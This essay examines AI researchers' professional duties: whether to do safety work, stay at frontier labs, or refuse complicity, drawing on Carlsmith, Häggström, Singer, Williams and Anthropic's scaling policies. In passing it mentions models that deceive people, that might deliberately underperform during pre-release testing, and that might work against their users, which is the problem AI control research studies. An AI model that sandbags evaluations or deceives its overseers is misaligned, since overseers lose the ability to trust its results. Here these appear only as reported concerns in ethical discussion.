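# The professional duties of AI researchers: safety work, its exceptions and its moral demands

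## The question and the terms needed to answer it

The professional duties of AI researchers are the moral obligations of people who study, build or test artificial intelligence systems for a living. The most disputed of these duties concern safety work, which is research and engineering meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Some people in the field believe that future systems could kill everyone. A number of them still work for frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and so help build the systems they fear. Whether they may do so, and whether other people with the right skills have a duty to join them, are questions of moral philosophy.

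People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about whether to work at a company building it. Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explained in November 2025 why he was moving from a grant-making organisation to a frontier lab, although he thinks the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's whole future. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the answer to whether someone should work at such a company is always "No". Carlsmith thinks no lab has an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than humans without an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, and the forum post makes much the same complaint. A better estimate of the risk would probably not resolve much of their disagreement.

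### Who does the work

AI safety is loosely defined, but it has a recognisable central concern. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, identifies this as existential risk: the possibility that AI systems powerful enough to rival humanity for control of the world will have goals at odds with human values. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists more technical concerns, including robustness (whether a system holds up under unusual conditions) and alignment (whether it pursues what people want it to pursue). The neighbouring field of AI ethics focuses more on present harms such as bias and the loss of privacy. The border between the two fields matters little for questions of duty, since an engineer who stops a chatbot from helping a poisoner is doing safety work whichever department she works in.

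Safety researchers look for failures of this sort and try to prevent them. Capabilities researchers try to make AI systems able to do more, for example by finding better ways to train them. Engineers write and run the software that both groups depend on. Many people move between the three jobs or hold two at once. These job titles describe what people are trying to do but are a poor guide to the effects of their work.

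A technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully lowers the chance that the model will do something nobody asked for, but it also gives the company a better product to sell. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, a forum post by a critic of the labs, counts this among its reasons for staying away from them, and extends the point to tools for inspecting models. It also describes how a researcher's findings about a dangerous capability can give colleagues the idea of building it. Carlsmith thinks that parts of the safety community have been too fastidious about such side effects, though he allows that there are arguments on both sides. The balance of benefit and harm presumably differs a good deal from one job to the next, so knowing that a researcher works on safety is not enough to tell whether she is making things better.

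### Four questions

People arguing about all this tend to run four questions together:

- Must a person who is able to do safety work take it up?
- Must someone who already does it continue?
- May a researcher help to build systems that she believes to be dangerous?
- Can morality ever require her to help build them?

A person can have a duty to take up work without a duty to continue it, or the reverse. Nobody has to become a mountain guide, but a guide who is halfway up with a party of beginners can't go home because she has lost interest. A person who had a duty to help with something may, after some years, have done her share. So an argument that talented graduates should go into AI safety does not yet show that they must stay in it until retirement, and a tired researcher who may now leave could still have had a duty to start.

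The question of permission also troubles people outside the labs. Matuschak (2023) is a software designer who had begun to have ideas for systems that use language models. In *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?*, he wondered whether designing these systems, or even talking about them in public, would make AI risk worse. He then asked, "Worse enough that I have a moral obligation to desist?" He saw that a yes might more or less end his career. His phrasing usefully separates contributing to a danger from contributing enough to have to stop.

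An employee's conduct can deserve a different verdict from her company's. Carlsmith tentatively thinks that Anthropic, the lab he joined, does more good than harm, but he says his decision does not depend on this. He reasons that a new employee will by default strengthen whatever the institution is already doing, so joining a harmful one is usually harmful. Her particular work may still do good, but she then has to ask whether doing good from inside a harmful institution is permissible, and weighing the good and bad effects may not settle that. Carlsmith has a fairly strong intuition that working at such an institution is both good and permissible for some people he knows. An intuition about friends and colleagues is weak evidence, and he does not do the full calculation. But he is right that it takes further argument to get from "the lab is harmful" to "nobody should work there".

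A requirement is stronger than a permission. If a researcher is required to help build a system, she is also permitted to, but she may decline many of the things she is permitted to do. The claim that she is required to help tends to enter the discussion indirectly. Suppose that able people must do safety work, and that the most useful safety work happens inside frontier labs, where it makes the products better. Then a duty to work on safety starts to look like a duty to help build the systems that cause the worry. Someone can consistently believe that researchers must work on safety and must not help build dangerous systems, provided that there is worthwhile safety work to do elsewhere.

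### What "must" can mean

An absolute duty is one that nothing can outweigh. A person who took truthfulness to be absolute, as Kant did, would refuse to lie even to a murderer asking where her friend was hiding. Other philosophers hold that such a rule binds only until breaking it would prevent a sufficiently great harm, a view called threshold deontology. The duties usually proposed as absolute are prohibitions, such as the one on deliberately killing the innocent, which *Moral Absolutes* discusses. Absolute duties to act are harder to fulfil because two of them may require a person to be in different places at the same time, while she can obey any number of prohibitions at once by doing nothing.

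A pro tanto duty always counts but can be outweighed by a stronger one. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) gives the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but breaks the promise to help accident victims. The promise still counts, so the friend is owed an explanation. Ross called such duties "prima facie" but apologised for the term, because it suggests something that only appears at first glance to be a moral consideration.

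An imperfect duty requires a person to pursue an end but leaves some choice of when, how and how much. Someone with an imperfect duty to help the poor may choose the charity and the month, but may not go through life giving nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), imperfect duties bind no less than perfect ones, but specify less in advance about what will fulfil them. If reducing the danger from AI is an imperfect duty, an engineer might fulfil it at forty instead of twenty-five, or by some means other than her job, but she would not fulfil it if she always found something better to do.

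A role obligation is a duty that a person has because of a position she holds. A lifeguard on shift must watch the water, and a strong swimmer sunbathing on the same beach need not, even if he would be just as good at it. Simmons (2012), in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, reports the definition given by the philosopher Michael Hardimon, on which the function of the role fixes what the duty requires and the role itself supplies the duty's force. (The sunbather does acquire a duty if he sees a child drowning. It is just not a lifeguard's duty.)

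Supererogatory acts are good to do but not required. J. O. Urmson's 1958 example was a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. A more everyday example is giving a kidney to a stranger, which a person can decline to do without failing in any duty. An imperfect duty to help others is different, because someone who never helps anybody has failed in it, even though no particular refusal was wrong. The claim that nobody is obliged to take a job in AI safety is compatible with either idea, and people who make it don't always make clear which they mean.

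Finally, an exception makes an act permissible, while an excuse leaves it wrong but reduces the blame. Austin (1956) illustrated the difference with two explanations for dropping a tea-tray. "An emotional storm was about to break out" is a justification, because it gives a reason why dropping the tray was sensible. "There was a wasp" is an excuse, because dropping the tray was still bad but the person is less to blame for it. *The Power of Excuses* draws the same distinction with more serious cases. A parent who praises a gunman's hideous sweater to save her child has lied, but she needs no excuse because the lie was right in the circumstances. If the police frighten a witness into false testimony that helps convict an innocent person, the witness has done wrong, but the intimidation may excuse her to some degree.

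Tiredness can excuse a lapse, or it can change a person's obligations by making her unfit to carry them out. *The Power of Excuses* counts tiredness and stress as excuses because they plausibly leave a person's obligations as they were. That seems right for a surgeon who snaps at a nurse at the end of a long night, but not for one who has been awake for thirty hours and hands the next operation to a rested colleague. The second surgeon has nothing to be forgiven for, since she was no longer fit to operate.

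### An invented case

A hypothetical researcher at a frontier lab tests models before the company releases them. She thinks there is a 10% chance that such systems will kill everyone within a decade. Her tests catch real faults. If she left, a less careful colleague would probably replace her. She is exhausted, and a university has offered her a post.

Serious people share her estimate. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, also judges the current risk to be well into double digits, though he grants that others can contest the figure and that no reliable estimates exist. He asks the reader to imagine a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Ten such jumps carry a total risk of just under 10%, so the researcher's figure is roughly equivalent to one jump a year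 for ten years with all of humanity in the car. The expected number of deaths is about 800 million. Häggström is wary of resting a case on such calculations when the probability is minute, because decision theorists dispute whether it is sound to multiply a tiny chance by a vast loss, but that worry hardly applies at 10%.

But the 10% is the risk of catastrophe from the technology as a whole, across all the companies building it. It is not the chance that her own work will cause the catastrophe, or how much the risk would fall if she resigned. The case doesn't include either of those numbers, and she would have trouble estimating them herself.

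Her tests also can't establish with certainty that a model is safe. In the first version of its testing framework, published in 2023, OpenAI proposed to test models for dangerous abilities in four areas: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and acting without human direction. Häggström objects that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter after release, and that a sufficiently capable model might deliberately underperform during testing. She can be very good at finding faults and still clear a model that later does harm, and the company may have released it partly because she cleared it.

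Two other details are open on purpose. Her replacement would probably be less careful, but the case doesn't specify how many more faults he would miss. It also doesn't specify what she would do at the university. She might continue safety research there, in which case she would be leaving only the lab. If she taught introductory statistics instead, she would be giving up safety work too, and anyone who thinks she has a duty to continue it would have a stronger objection.

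People hold four different views on cases like hers. Some think that able researchers must do safety work and must stay in the labs to do it. Others think that researchers must refuse to help build dangerous systems, even if their role would be to make those systems safer. A more moderate view is that the duty to do safety work is weighty but has exceptions, so her other obligations or her health could release her from it. Still others think that most safety work goes beyond duty, so it would be admirable for her to stay but not wrong for her to leave.

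## The view that able researchers must do safety work and stay in the labs

Hardly anyone says outright that a talented researcher has an obligation to work at a frontier lab. Anyone making the case must combine arguments that people usually offer separately. Two are general moral principles, that whoever helps to create a danger must guard against it and that whoever can prevent a great harm with a modest sacrifice must do so. The others are specific to AI. They are that researchers can do some safety work only inside a frontier lab, and that somebody is going to build the dangerous systems anyway, so careful people had better take part. Together, these arguments seem to leave the exhausted researcher in the invented case with no acceptable reason to leave.

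### Creating a danger and preventing one

If a builder digs a trench across a public footpath and leaves it unfenced, passers-by who notice it may owe the next person a warning, but the builder owes more, even if some passers-by have the tools to fence it. On this argument, researchers who helped to make a dangerous model are in the builder's position. They needn't have done anything wrong by helping to make it, just as digging a trench needn't be wrong. Their duty therefore differs from what Ross called duties of reparation, which depend on an earlier wrongful act.

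The argument applies only to people who have contributed, so it can't show that a graduate who has never trained a model must take up safety work. Contributors can also comply easily by stopping. On this account, a researcher who declines to help with the next model doesn't have to protect anyone from it, just as a builder who stops digging before she reaches the footpath has nothing to fence.

Stopping work on AI models does less to address the dangers of those already in use. If a researcher cleared a model for release and later realises that her tests had a gap, she ought to tell somebody, even if she has changed jobs, but that might take her only a week. Similarly, a builder who has dug a trench may pay someone else to fence it and doesn't have to stand beside it forever. It would be strange if one engineer among thousands had to spend thirty years guarding a model to which most of the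 others contributed more.

The argument from rescue reaches further. Peter Singer set it out in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), prompted by the famine in East Bengal. Someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even though she will ruin her clothes. Singer explained this by the principle that people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He also offered a weaker version, which excuses a person who would have to give up anything morally significant, and he thought that even this would change how people in rich countries live. He denied that it matters how far away the victim is or how many other people could help.

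This principle applies to any able person, including an engineer who writes payroll software and has never thought about AI. Suppose that retraining and spending her career on safety work would lower the chance of everyone dying by one in a hundred million. With eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving 80 lives, and she would give up an interesting job to do it. If the walker must ruin her clothes to save one child, it is hard to see why the engineer may keep working on payroll software. This is probably the best argument for the view.

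The engineer's case is less secure than the pond case, though, because the walker knows that the child is drowning and that wading in will help, while safety work can also speed up the technology. If the engineer thinks there is a 51% chance that her career lowers the risk by that amount and a 49% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount, the expected gain falls from 80 lives to 1.6. Singer's principle would still apply to 1.6 lives, but nobody can tell 51% from 49% in a matter like this, so she can't know whether to expect a gain or a loss.

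Nor does the principle single out AI. Singer wanted his readers to give money for famine relief. An engineer who already gives away much of a good salary might have to stop doing so if she took a worse-paid safety job, and the lives that her money saves are certainly of comparable moral importance. She has a duty to switch only if safety work would prevent more harm than what she does now. (Philosophers also dispute how much Singer can ask anyone to give up.)

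### Whether the work has to happen inside a lab

A researcher with a duty to do safety work must still decide where to do it. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives access as the main reason to work in a lab. Lab staff may have stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than people outside. Those trying to improve the company's safety procedures can also talk to the people who will have to follow them.

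Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the organisation, gave another reason in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. A safety idea doesn't do much good until someone works through the details of putting it into a product, and people at the labs are well placed to do that. The host, Nathan Labenz, thought this advantage varies by subject. A new generation of models sometimes deceives people when the previous one didn't, so aligning the best freely available model may be quite different from aligning the newest one. But research on reading a model's internal workings is at such an early stage that people can still make progress with older models.

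Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic and is married to its president, makes a similar argument about companies. According to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, Karnofsky thinks that only a competitive frontier company can take some of the steps that reduce the risk, but that outside groups have their own advantages and can do just as much good.

Todd's own example of good outside work was Redwood Research, an independent group that helped pioneer AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it might be working against its users. Some work also has to be done by outsiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, requires outside experts to review some of its risk reports and bars anyone with a financial interest in Anthropic from being a reviewer. If every able safety researcher worked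 for a lab and held its shares, nobody could do this job. The need for inside work is a reason for some researchers to be in labs, but it gives a particular researcher a duty to be there only if she would be much less useful elsewhere.

### Whether anyone should be building it

People who think the labs shouldn't be developing advanced AI at all may ask why a conscientious person should help one. One answer is that advanced AI could do so much good that developing it carefully is itself a duty. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths and called those deaths a form of murder. But he was arguing for speed, and he counted the precautionary principle among his enemies.

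A more careful version would start from people who are already ill. If a well-made system would find a cure ten years sooner, everyone who dies of the disease in those ten years loses a great deal by the delay. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared such losses with the loss from extinction. Counting all the people who might live in the future, he reckoned that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He recognised that speed matters more to someone who counts only people alive now.

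Carlsmith thinks that even people alive today would probably do better if the world waited at least a few years for a better understanding of safety before building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He also thinks that humanity will eventually need advanced AI, or something equally capable, to come anywhere near its potential. The benefits could therefore support a duty to develop AI at some point, but they don't give a researcher a duty to help a company that is developing it too early.

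In Carlsmith's view, this leaves one viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now, which is that somebody else may build it otherwise. He notes that people can misuse this justification, as when someone says that others will build it anyway and that he wants to be part of the action. Even when made honestly, the argument requires both that staying out would not prevent superintelligence from being built and that taking part carefully would make the outcome better. The first claim can be true and the second false, since a careful lab also releases impressive products and gives its competitors a reason to hurry.

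Some evidence supports the second claim. 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's 2023 safety policy influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which adopted similar policies within a year. Carlsmith feels worse about a world without Anthropic than about the world as it is, but he cautions that the comparison depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If its safety researchers had spread out across governments, universities and rival labs, the world without Anthropic might not look so bad.

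A more theoretical objection is that the race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If every lab builds advanced AI because the others will, the labs together bring about what each says it can't prevent. Some decision theorists think that someone in this position should choose as if choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. A lab that followed this advice might have to stop building, because that is what it wants all labs to do.

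Carlsmith replies in a footnote that some actors in the race seem set on charging ahead regardless of what anyone else does. Their decisions don't follow the same reasoning as Anthropic's, so Anthropic stopping would give no reason to expect them to stop too. This seems right about reckless labs but does less to excuse careful ones. Suppose that three cautious labs each carry on because of a single reckless one. They are reasoning alike, so by this theory they should ask what would happen if all three stopped. The reckless lab might win, or it might slow down for lack of rivals to copy and outrun. Carlsmith doesn't settle cases like this.

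In another footnote, Carlsmith extends the question to individuals who join harmful institutions. Even if a researcher's own work there would do more good than harm, he writes, she may have to consider how her choice is linked to other people's choices, or which policy she would have picked before she knew her own situation. He doesn't work through the full calculation, but his intuition is that at least some of the people he knows at AI companies are right to be there, both by this test and by ordinary moral ones. The best policy by this test isn't obvious. Few independent critics would be left if everyone who fears AI joined a lab, but if they all stayed out, the labs would have no worried staff, which Todd told The Cognitive Revolution would also be a scary world. A sensible policy for the whole group would put some people inside and some outside, so it would not require every able researcher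 to stay.

### Why Carlsmith went, and what 80,000 Hours advises

Carlsmith's move to Anthropic is a useful test of the view because he accepts so much of what its critics say. He puts the probability of catastrophe in the double digits, and thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic will cause human extinction or disempowerment, or play an important part in it. He spent much of a year working out the most promising plan he could for making superintelligence safe, and it amounts to getting lucky or getting weaker AI systems to solve the problem in time. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company attempt this with current knowledge, and he supports efforts to bring about a global halt. But he rejects the conclusions that Anthropic should shut down by itself and that nobody worried about safety should work there.

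He went because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. The job was to help design the document that describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its model, Claude, and he thought his background suited him to it. He also wanted to see first-hand the business he had been writing about. One objection to the job was that the worst danger comes from models that disobey even simple instructions, such as not to take over the world, so improving the instructions won't help much. He gave this objection some weight but decided the work was still worth trying.

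He agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely about AI as long as he made clear he was speaking for himself, and that he would need the company's approval only to write about his own work there. He said he would count it as a strong reason to leave if he couldn't do the public writing he wanted to do. If he concluded that joining was a mistake, he hoped to admit it and leave, though he thought he was more likely to leave because he had found something more useful to do. He wasn't sure he was making the right decision, and he never suggested that it would have been wrong to stay where he was.

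80,000 Hours is similarly cautious. Its advice, last substantially revised in August 2024, is "it's complicated". It recommends considering jobs that aim directly at the largest risks, such as alignment research or protecting models from theft, and thinks a person can reduce risk in such a job even if the company as a whole is making things worse. It advises against most other jobs, including research on more powerful models, sales and fundraising, unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leadership. It also advises people who do join to keep friends and savings outside the company, and to keep asking themselves whether they could still leave.

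80,000 Hours sounds more urgent in its 2026 page *What should you do next?*, which tells staff at frontier companies that they have rare influence and may soon lose it. The page also treats leaving as a way to use that influence, since two of its three examples, all from OpenAI, are people who left. One is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and the other founded a project that publishes forecasts about AI. In the third example, some current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments.

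Most of these writers argue that working at a lab is permissible, or that it is the best choice for some people. To show that anyone must do it, they would need the further premise that people must always do the best thing they can. Some consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes alone, accept this premise. Many other people don't, because there is nearly always something better they could be doing, and few of them believe they are nearly always acting wrongly. Singer's principle is less demanding, and it might be enough to show that a researcher must work at a lab if the job requires little sacrifice from her and clearly prevents a great deal of harm.

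Neither premise implies an absolute duty to stay. A researcher who must always do the most good has to leave once another job becomes more useful, whereas an absolute duty would require her to stay even if her work had stopped helping or had started to make things worse. None of these writers defends such a duty. Carlsmith sets conditions, and 80,000 Hours wants people to be ready to quit. Todd suggested in the same interview that people write down in advance what would make them reconsider, and make the commitment to a friend who will hold them to it.

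### If the lab does not stop

Staying at a lab is easier to defend if the lab will stop when its work becomes too dangerous. Carlsmith wrote in November 2025 that a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and that he wished he were more confident it would. Three months later the company withdrew its general promise to pause.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations on its own.

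In its explanation, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had expected clearer warnings. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Slower studies give ambiguous results, and more powerful models have appeared by the time they end. The company had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became plainer, but found that the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research organisation, thinks that nobody can currently meet the security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers. Anthropic says it could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

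Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when all of its competitors at that level can make a strong case that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. In other circumstances, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

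These commitments do not require a lab to stop if it is in a close race with at least one careless competitor. But that is the situation people have in mind when they say that careful researchers should stay because others will build the technology anyway.

thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and some of them now consider such promises from any lab worthless. Anthropic can reply that it is better to withdraw a promise openly than to leave one in place that it might be unable to honour. That is a reasonable defence of the revision, but it won't satisfy an employee who joined because of the promise.

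How much this weakens the case for staying depends on the job. If an engineer's work does good only by helping a responsible company succeed, she has lost part of her reason for doing it. A safety researcher can still find faults at a company that won't stop, and if no rule will stop it, there is more need for someone inside to notice problems and object. Todd was sympathetic to this but doubted that most people could manage it. He told The Cognitive Revolution that people who disagree with their company's mission tend to quit after only a couple of years.

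### The verdict on the invented case

A defender of this view would tell the tired researcher to stay. She has helped release models, so she owes some protection to the people they might harm. Her tests catch faults, she needs access to unreleased models to run them, and the person who replaced her would probably be less careful. If she is exhausted, she should take a long break and come back.

That may be good advice, but the arguments don't make it compulsory. She could do most of what she owes as a contributor by handing over her work properly and warning her colleagues about any weaknesses in her tests. Singer's principle would require her to stay if staying prevented much more harm than anything she could do at the university, and if the sacrifice were one she could reasonably bear. Her 10% estimate doesn't show that, because it is the risk from the whole technology. If the university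 post would let her examine the labs' models as an independent reviewer, the same principle might require her to take it. And if she is so tired that she misses faults she used to catch, the main reason for keeping her in the job has gone. She would have to stay regardless only if the duty were absolute, and none of the arguments for staying show that it is.

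## The view that researchers must refuse to help build dangerous systems

The exhausted researcher might be free to stay at her lab even if she has no duty to. Some people deny this because they think frontier labs are doing something nobody has the right to do, and that a conscientious person won't help them, even by testing their models for faults. Some appeal to the rights of the people the labs endanger, and others to what it means to take part in a wrong. A third group thinks safety work can itself make a catastrophe more likely or more severe.

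### Risking everyone's life without asking

In the drawbridge example Häggström uses, the taxi driver at least asks his passengers before he jumps. Häggström compares him with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking. The passengers also know the odds of a crash, while nobody has a reliable estimate of the odds of an AI disaster. Such a disaster could also kill far more people. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger obligation to show restraint than the driver has.

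Häggström doesn't demand that anyone bring the risk down to zero. Even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to do in 1914, and nobody should stay indoors on that account. Some level of risk must therefore be low enough. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe she would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He admitted that his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström uses the term more loosely, for the risk a person would accept in order to continue developing AI. He doesn't give his own figure but says that it is far below the current risk.

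Häggström's main warning about the Faust parameter is that risks accumulate. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 as well, and for each new model from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Suppose that every release carries an independent 2% chance of killing everyone. The chance that humanity survives *n* releases is then 0.98 to the power *n*, which is 82% after ten releases and first falls below 50% after 35. To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2%, each one could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

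The risks from the releases may not be independent. If the same unknown fact about these systems determines whether they are all safe, surviving the first few is good evidence that the rest are safe, and the total risk might be little more than 2%. But later models will be more capable and probably more dangerous. Either way, someone who would accept a 2% risk for the whole enterprise hasn't accepted it for each model. Aaronson's definition implies this, since humanity can learn the answers to its greatest questions only once.

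It is harder to say how eight billion people could give their permission. In medicine, informed consent means that each patient may refuse. Häggström admits that if everyone had the same right over large engineering projects, any one person could block them, and the technological progress that has made the world so much richer would stop. He reports the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that anything weaker should not be called informed consent, because individuals could not opt out. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent instead of individual consent. This would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and no country has held such an election.

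This principle is weaker than the taxi example suggests, because a passenger can avoid the risk by refusing the ride, while a voter who loses an election bears the same risk as everyone else. It is also unclear who should vote. Americans could elect a government that let American companies go ahead, but they couldn't consent on behalf of Norwegians.

Aaronson would probably reply that innovators have never had this kind of permission. He asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power or the car, which all caused enormous upheaval. He also thinks people who stop a technology can do great harm while feeling sure they are saving the world. His example is the campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, which he believes forced countries to burn more fossil fuels.

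These are good reasons not to demand a vote on every invention, but they are much weaker for an invention as dangerous as Häggström believes AI to be. Nobody thought the printing press had a one in ten chance of killing everyone. If Aaronson shared Häggström's double-digit estimate of the risk, then by his own Faust parameter he should stop. In 2023 he accepted no such estimate and pointed out that ChatGPT had, as far as he knew, killed nobody. The two men seem to disagree mainly about how large the risk is, and less about how much risk is acceptable.

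Häggström concludes that it is morally impermissible for the leading companies to build ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't kill everyone. He doesn't think they can claim not to know the risk, since Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put it at between 10% and 25% in 2023. He also doesn't think a company is excused because another would do the same. His argument concerns companies and the people who run them. He wants the public to tell the labs to stop and wants governments to regulate them fiercely, but he doesn't say what the labs' employees should do.

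Carlsmith shows that someone can accept most of this argument and still take the job. He thinks a private business shouldn't have the power to endanger everyone alive, yet he works for one that he thinks may be doing so. To show that he shouldn't work there, Häggström would need a further premise about contributing to someone else's wrongdoing.

### Sharing in someone else's wrong

Philosophers call this kind of responsibility complicity, and they disagree about what it requires. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses wrongs that many people commit together, where each person makes little difference. One of his examples is a person who helps design a car that the manufacturer knowingly sells with a dangerous fuel system. Kutz thinks people share responsibility for what a group does when they intend to play a part in it, whether or not their part changes the outcome. On his account,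 a researcher can't clear herself by pointing out that the model would have been much the same without her.

Herlinde Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* puts less weight on intentions. Pauer-Studer suggests that a person can be complicit because her professional role depends on the principles of the organisation she works for. A model tester is a plausible example. She may have excellent intentions, but the company decides what counts as a pass. If the standard is far too low, she can do her job perfectly and still help the company do wrong.

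The most detailed account is in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) by Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin. In a later summary, *On complicity and compromise: a précis* (2017), they define complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. The contribution must partly cause the wrong, or at least be capable of it. People who commit a wrong together are worse than complicit, because each bears full responsibility. Someone who ignores a wrong may be less than complicit, if ignoring it has no effect.

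A contributor can be complicit in a wrong without wanting it to happen. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, an article that applies Lepora and Goodin's account to fertility medicine, lists the conditions for complicity. The contributor must act voluntarily, and she must know, or be to blame for not knowing, that she is contributing and that what she is contributing to is wrong.

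If releasing these models is wrong, a researcher who thinks they might kill everyone meets all of these conditions, while a colleague who thinks the danger is science fiction might not. It seems unfair to blame her more than him because she has thought harder about the risk. But he may be to blame for his ignorance, since he works with many people who could explain the risk to him.

Complicity also comes in degrees. Lepora and Goodin measure it by how central the contribution is, how close it is to the wrong, whether anyone can reverse it, and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A researcher who invents a better way to train the next model is highly complicit by nearly all of these measures. Her work is central, her colleagues can't unlearn it, and she shares the company's aim of building a more capable model. A safety tester is less complicit because her job is to look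 for reasons not to release the model. But her approval may be one of the last steps before release, which brings her contribution close to the wrong.

If someone else would have done the same work, a person's contribution may be less central. Reagle explains in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* that Lepora and Goodin call a contribution essential if the wrong couldn't have happened without it in any similar situation. Someone who smuggles a rifle past security to an assassin makes an essential contribution. A second assassin who waits in case the first one misses makes only a potentially essential contribution. Few researchers at a large lab make essential contributions in this sense. The philosopher Gregory Mellema has a stricter account. *An ethical defense of safer supply*, an article about services for people who use drugs, illustrates it with a man who sells a gun to a murderer. On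 this account, the seller is complicit even if the murderer could have bought a gun elsewhere or used a kitchen knife.

Profiting from a wrong can also connect a person to it. The legal philosopher John Gardner discusses companies that profit from roads or railways that a country built with slave labour. He thinks these companies arguably do wrong too, though he warns that calling this complicity can be misleading. Many lab employees own shares in their company, and a tester with shares profits from the models she failed to stop as well as the ones she improved.

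So it isn't hard to show that lab employees would be complicit if their companies are doing wrong. But Lepora and Goodin don't conclude that a person must always refuse. They think contributing to a wrong remains wrong in itself, yet may be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. Aid workers faced this choice in 1994, when people who had taken part in the Rwandan genocide controlled many of the refugee camps across the border and diverted some of the food. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières pulled out, while other sections stayed for a time because the camps were also full of hungry families. A reasonable person could have made either decision. If complicity can be justified in this way, the duty to avoid it can be outweighed, and someone who thinks researchers must refuse whatever the consequences needs another argument.

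### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams gave a reason to distrust this kind of weighing in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), which criticizes the best-known consequentialist theory. He imagines George, a young chemist in poor health who can't find work. George's wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down, it will go to a chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the research more zealously. By taking the job, George would support his family and slow the research.

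A utilitarian has to tell George to take the job, and will find the answer obvious. Williams expected many people to doubt that it could be right. He thought that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, as opposed to what other people will do if we refuse. George has also built his life partly on his opposition to these weapons. If he has to set it aside whenever there is a keener candidate, his actions no longer come from his own convictions, and Williams called this an attack on his integrity.

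George's closest counterpart at a frontier lab is a capabilities researcher who fears the technology and takes the job to keep it from going to someone more enthusiastic. She does good only if she is worse at the work than that person would be. Joe Rogero, who advises software engineers never to join a frontier lab, says he wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on him not being too good at his job. This worry is practical as well as moral, because people who spend all day on a problem tend to want to solve it.

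A safety tester is in a different position, because she does good by doing her job well and may believe in it completely. If preventing a catastrophe is the main project of her life, leaving might damage her integrity more than staying would. Williams's example also doesn't establish a general duty, because it depends on what George believes. A chemist who had no objection to the weapons would not protect his integrity by refusing to work on them. If he ought to refuse, there must be another reason, such as the harm the weapons do.

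This kind of difference matters to Carlsmith, who thinks a person can have a good role in a harmful institution. Aaronson made a similar point when his friends asked how he could defend OpenAI's existence. He told them his job was to make its products safer, for instance by hiding a statistical watermark in their output, and asked whether they would rather he didn't.

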